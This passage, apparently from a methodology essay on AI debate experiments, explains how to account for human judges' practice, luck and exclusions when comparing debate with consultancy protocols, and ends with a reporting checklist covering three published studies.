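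The two counts are hard to separate if judges switch protocols at random, because they rise together. The counts separate when a judge completes a block of debates before any consultancies, which is one advantage of designs that start with a block under a single protocol.

A study can collect many judgments with little variation in experience. Before their main test, the 21 judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had each answered 48 questions in training and screening and an average of about 112 in the trial experiments. During the test, their total rose from roughly 160 items to 205, about a third of a doubling. With the gain in the example, that would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. A flat curve within the test would therefore not be evidence that beginners don't learn.

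The extended model can also be used to estimate roughly how much unequal practice could have affected the comparison by Michael and colleagues. If the 19 participants shared the work evenly, each judged about eight human debates and five human consultancies, which is only about half a doubling more practice with debate on the logarithmic scale. That difference could explain the whole effect of −0.7 only if each doubling added 1.3 to the log odds, enough to raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 85%, and learning that fast is hard to believe.

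But if each judge had completed ten more debates before the counted sessions began, the difference would be about 2.5 doublings, and a gain of 0.28 per doubling would be enough. The paper describes pilots but doesn't report how many debates each participant judged in them. Neither calculation accounts for general experience, which would have favoured the later consultancies.

### Analyzing a study with few judges

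With about 20 judges, researchers should choose a simple model before they see the results. It could include the protocol, one measure of experience, and random effects for judges and questions. If the model also lets the gap between protocols vary by judge, the estimate of that variation will be uncertain, but leaving it out would assume that all judges benefit equally from debate. Researchers can plot finer interactions without claiming to have measured them.

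The usual p-values from mixed models are also more reliable with many judges than with 20. A method Carro and colleagues used for group discussions is a useful check. People who discuss a debate in the same room influence one another, so the researchers calculated the net change in correct answers for each room. They then randomly flipped the signs of these changes to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the observed one.

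An analyst can do the same with judges in place of rooms. They subtract each judge's accuracy in consultancy from that judge's accuracy in debate, then flip the signs of these differences at random. With 21 judges, there are about two million combinations of signs. The analyst doesn't have to guess the within-judge correlation but must assume that the judges worked separately. The participants who met to share tips about GPT-4 may have picked up the same habits, so even counting them as 19 independent people could overstate the effective sample size.

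### Judges who seem much better than the rest

A judge's score depends on both skill and luck, and the top scorer in a group has usually been luckier than average. Suppose 20 judges all have a true accuracy of 84% and judge 20 debates each. On average, the highest score will be about 97%, and the top five scores will average about 93%. There is a 46% chance that at least one judge gets every debate right. If the top five judged another 20 debates each, their expected accuracy would be 84%.

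When judges do differ in skill, part of a high scorer's lead will last. The share of the lead that researchers should expect to see on new items is

$$R = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where *m* is the number of items behind the score. The two judges who made no errors in a combined 36 debates in the study by Michael and colleagues led the group average by 16 points. The model's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.024 in human debate. If each had judged 18 debates, *R* would be about 0.3, so the best forecast for their next debates is 89%. That is still better than average, but a developer who hired them expecting 100% would be disappointed.

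Judges' accuracy in the study by Khan and colleagues varied less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because some judges did much better than others against dishonest consultants. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because an average judge had about 23 debates but only about 11 dishonest consultants. If all judges had the same 88% chance of being right in debate and the same two-in-three chance against a dishonest consultant, the standard deviation of their scores would still be about 7 points in debate and 14 points against dishonest consultants. The mixed-effects estimates, which are meant to remove this noise, also suggest that skill varies more in consultancy, so the difference may well be real.

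To find out whether some judges are exceptionally good, researchers should use one set of items to identify them and another to measure their accuracy. An easier check is to compare each judge's score on odd-numbered items with their score on even-numbered ones. If the people who do best on one half are no better than average on the other, the ranking was mostly luck. The same caution applies to the scores of recruits who pass a training test.

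### What to report about judges' experience

Readers can account for judges' experience only if the paper describes it. The checklist below covers ten facts and shows what three studies reported for each. "Not reported" marks facts that seem to be missing from the paper's account of its human experiments.

| What to report | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
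| Prior background | 12 competitive debaters; 6 researchers, 3 of them with debating experience; 1 master's student with six years' study of Jewish legal reasoning | Fluent English speakers vetted for reasoning; debating experience not reported | English speakers from an online panel, with no expertise in the topics |
| Training hours | Not reported | One week of training, plus 1–2 hours on calibration; total hours not reported | None reported |
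| Practice items per judge | Not reported | 24 with answers, 24 without, then about 112 in trial experiments | None reported |
| Feedback rule | Correct answer after every session, plus group reviews | Correct answers during the training week only | No answers before the only judgment |
| Items per judge, by protocol | Not reported; averages of about 8 human debates, 5 human consultancies, 5 AI debates and 4 AI consultancies | About 11 under each of four protocols | One |
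| Order | Human debates first, consultancy from June, AI experts from July | Random question order, with protocols mixed | Does not apply |
| Time span | February to August 2023 | Four-week test from 20 December 2023, after five weeks of trials | Dates not reported |
| Exclusions | Not reported | 9 of 30 recruits; 34 of 987 possible test judgments missing | About 690 recruited and 507 kept; numbers for each reason and protocol not reported |
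| Accuracy by block | Not reported | For each experiment, but not within the test | Does not apply |
| Each judge's early and late items | Not reported | Not reported | Does not apply |

Averages can hide differences in how many sessions each judge completed. With a within-judge correlation of 0.05, the 413 sessions that Michael and colleagues collected would give about as much information as 200 independent ones if all 19 people completed equal numbers. If five people completed half of them, that figure would fall to about 175. A table of session counts with one row per judge and one column per protocol would let readers calculate this.

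The trial experiments before the main test in Khan and colleagues' study had a similar problem with practice items. The researchers assigned every experiment to all the judges, but the second one produced only 152 of the 336 judgments that 21 people could have given on its 16 questions. Some judges may therefore have started the test with much more practice than others, and the average of 112 does not show this difference.

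Excluding participants can bias results even when each person judges only one debate. Carro and colleagues kept about 73% of the people they recruited. They removed those who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, and in some cases randomly removed others to balance the number of people with correct and mistaken beliefs. Random removal shouldn't bias the results, but the attention check came after participants had read the arguments. If one protocol bored people more than another, more of its judges would fail the check and be removed, making the protocol look better than it should. Reporting how many people failed the check under each protocol would show whether this was likely.

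Average pay in that study also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The researchers changed the rates as they learned how long the tasks took, and some participants received bonuses. Higher pay could have attracted different people or encouraged more careful reading, so studies that use separate groups should report pay along with the rest of the checklist.

Accuracy by block covers everyone judging during one stage of the study, such as a two-week period, and may combine newcomers with judges who have been working for months. Accuracy on early and late items compares each person's own first and last judgments. A study in which people join at different times needs both figures, because newcomers can keep block accuracy flat even while every judge improves.

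Researchers should report the difference in accuracy between early and late items with its margin of error, separately for each protocol if there are enough judgments. Suppose 20 judges are right on 78% of their first ten items and 84% of their last ten. The six-point rise has a margin of about eight points, so the result is compatible with anything from a decline of about two points to a gain of about 14. Readers told only that the change was "not significant" could not distinguish this result from good evidence that practice made no difference.

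Researchers can also release one row of data for each judgment, including practice items. Each row needs the judge's anonymous code, the question, the protocol, the AI model or human expert, the date, the judge's item number, the verdict and the stated confidence. Readers could then test whether the gap between protocols still appears under a different model of judges' skill, and later studies could combine the data to estimate effects that a single study of 20 judges cannot.
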